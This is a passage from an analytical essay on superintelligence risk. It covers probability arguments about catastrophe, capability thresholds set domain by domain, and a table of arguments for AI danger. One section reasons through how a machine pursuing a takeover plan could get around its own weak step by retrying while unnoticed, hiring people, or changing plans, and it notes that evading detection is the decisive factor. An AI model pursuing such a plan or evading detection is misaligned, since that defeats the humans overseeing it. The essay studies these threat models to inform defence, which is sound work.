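If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to do it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, the median time until one of them does is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

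Most people who fear superintelligence think it would be far more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he says is equivalent to about 50,000 more biologists. He argues that a world with that many such people is likelier than such a machine and will come sooner. But by his formula, adding the machine to a world with 3,000 biologists would cut civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. Superintelligence is therefore unimportant in his model only if it is no more dangerous than a person or if people have already made the world extremely dangerous.

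The argument from savants depends least on any theory of intelligence. It requires only one ability, in one domain, strong enough for people to do catastrophic harm with it. It also supports a different conclusion from the other arguments, because the harmful goal belongs to a person. Müller and Cannon accept something close to it. They think highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, although they wouldn't call such AI superintelligent.

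### Could a weakness stop the machine?

A machine acting alone has no partner to make up for the abilities it lacks. Suppose a plan has five steps, each of which uses a different ability, and a machine succeeds 99 per cent of the time at four of them but only 5 per cent of the time at the fifth. Its average success rate across the steps is 80 per cent, but if the steps are independent, it will complete the plan less than 5 per cent of the time. AlphaGo is a more extreme case because it can only play Go.

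Great intelligence also doesn't remove every obstacle. Sotos points out that even a brilliant plan takes time if it needs seven billion doses of smallpox or transmitters all over the world, and people could discover and stop it in the meantime. Harm doesn't require great intelligence either, since snakes have tiny brains but bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them. Sotos concludes that securing laboratories, weapons and networks is worthwhile whether the attacker is a person or a superintelligence.

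A weakness gives less protection if the machine can avoid it, perhaps by choosing another plan, paying someone to do the difficult step, or using a different program. The machine might also keep trying. If nobody noticed its failures, the machine in the example would have a 63 per cent chance of completing the plan at least once in 20 attempts. If people shut it down after the first failure, its chance would remain 5 per cent. A weakness at avoiding detection is therefore more reassuring than a weakness at something a machine can hire a person to do.

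The required levels also change, because a machine needs to beat the defences that exist at the time, and defenders may have AI systems of their own. Someone who measured only the attacker's abilities couldn't tell who would win, however good the scale.

### Danger by domain

Companies that build the most capable models assess danger one domain at a time. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological risks but not the next.

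Neither decision required combining hacking and biology into one score or working out which model was more intelligent overall. A company only needs to order levels of capability within the domain and tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The second requirement is difficult because a model that falls short with one harness may pass with another. A series of thresholds also doesn't measure how far apart the levels are. The step from one biological threshold to the next might take a developer a month or ten years.

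Separate thresholds can miss dangerous combinations. If a third way to seize power needed level 3 in hacking, persuasion and biology, machine Y could carry it out while staying below a limit of 4 in each. Companies could look for such cases by testing models on whole plans as well as on single skills.

The following table lists the main arguments with the weakest kind of comparison that each can manage with.

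| Argument | Comparison it needs | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can | Dominance over people | Someone can build the first such machine |
| A series of improving machines will reach a dangerous level | An order and a threshold | Progress doesn't stall below the threshold |
| Each gain in design ability brings a proportionate gain in the next machine (Chalmers) | Equal intervals and a true zero | There is no limit below the level that matters |
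| Intelligence will become infinite in a finite time | Equal intervals, a true zero and no limit | Improvement never has a minimum time per step |
| AI will soon pass from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's because the gap is small | Equal intervals | Small gaps are quick to cross |
| A highly capable machine could have a harmful goal | A threshold | Ability doesn't bring good goals with it |
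| A machine could overpower humanity | Thresholds in the abilities that at least one plan uses | Defenders can't exploit its weaknesses |
| People could use narrow AI to cause a catastrophe (Sotos) | A threshold in one domain | The people have the other means they need |
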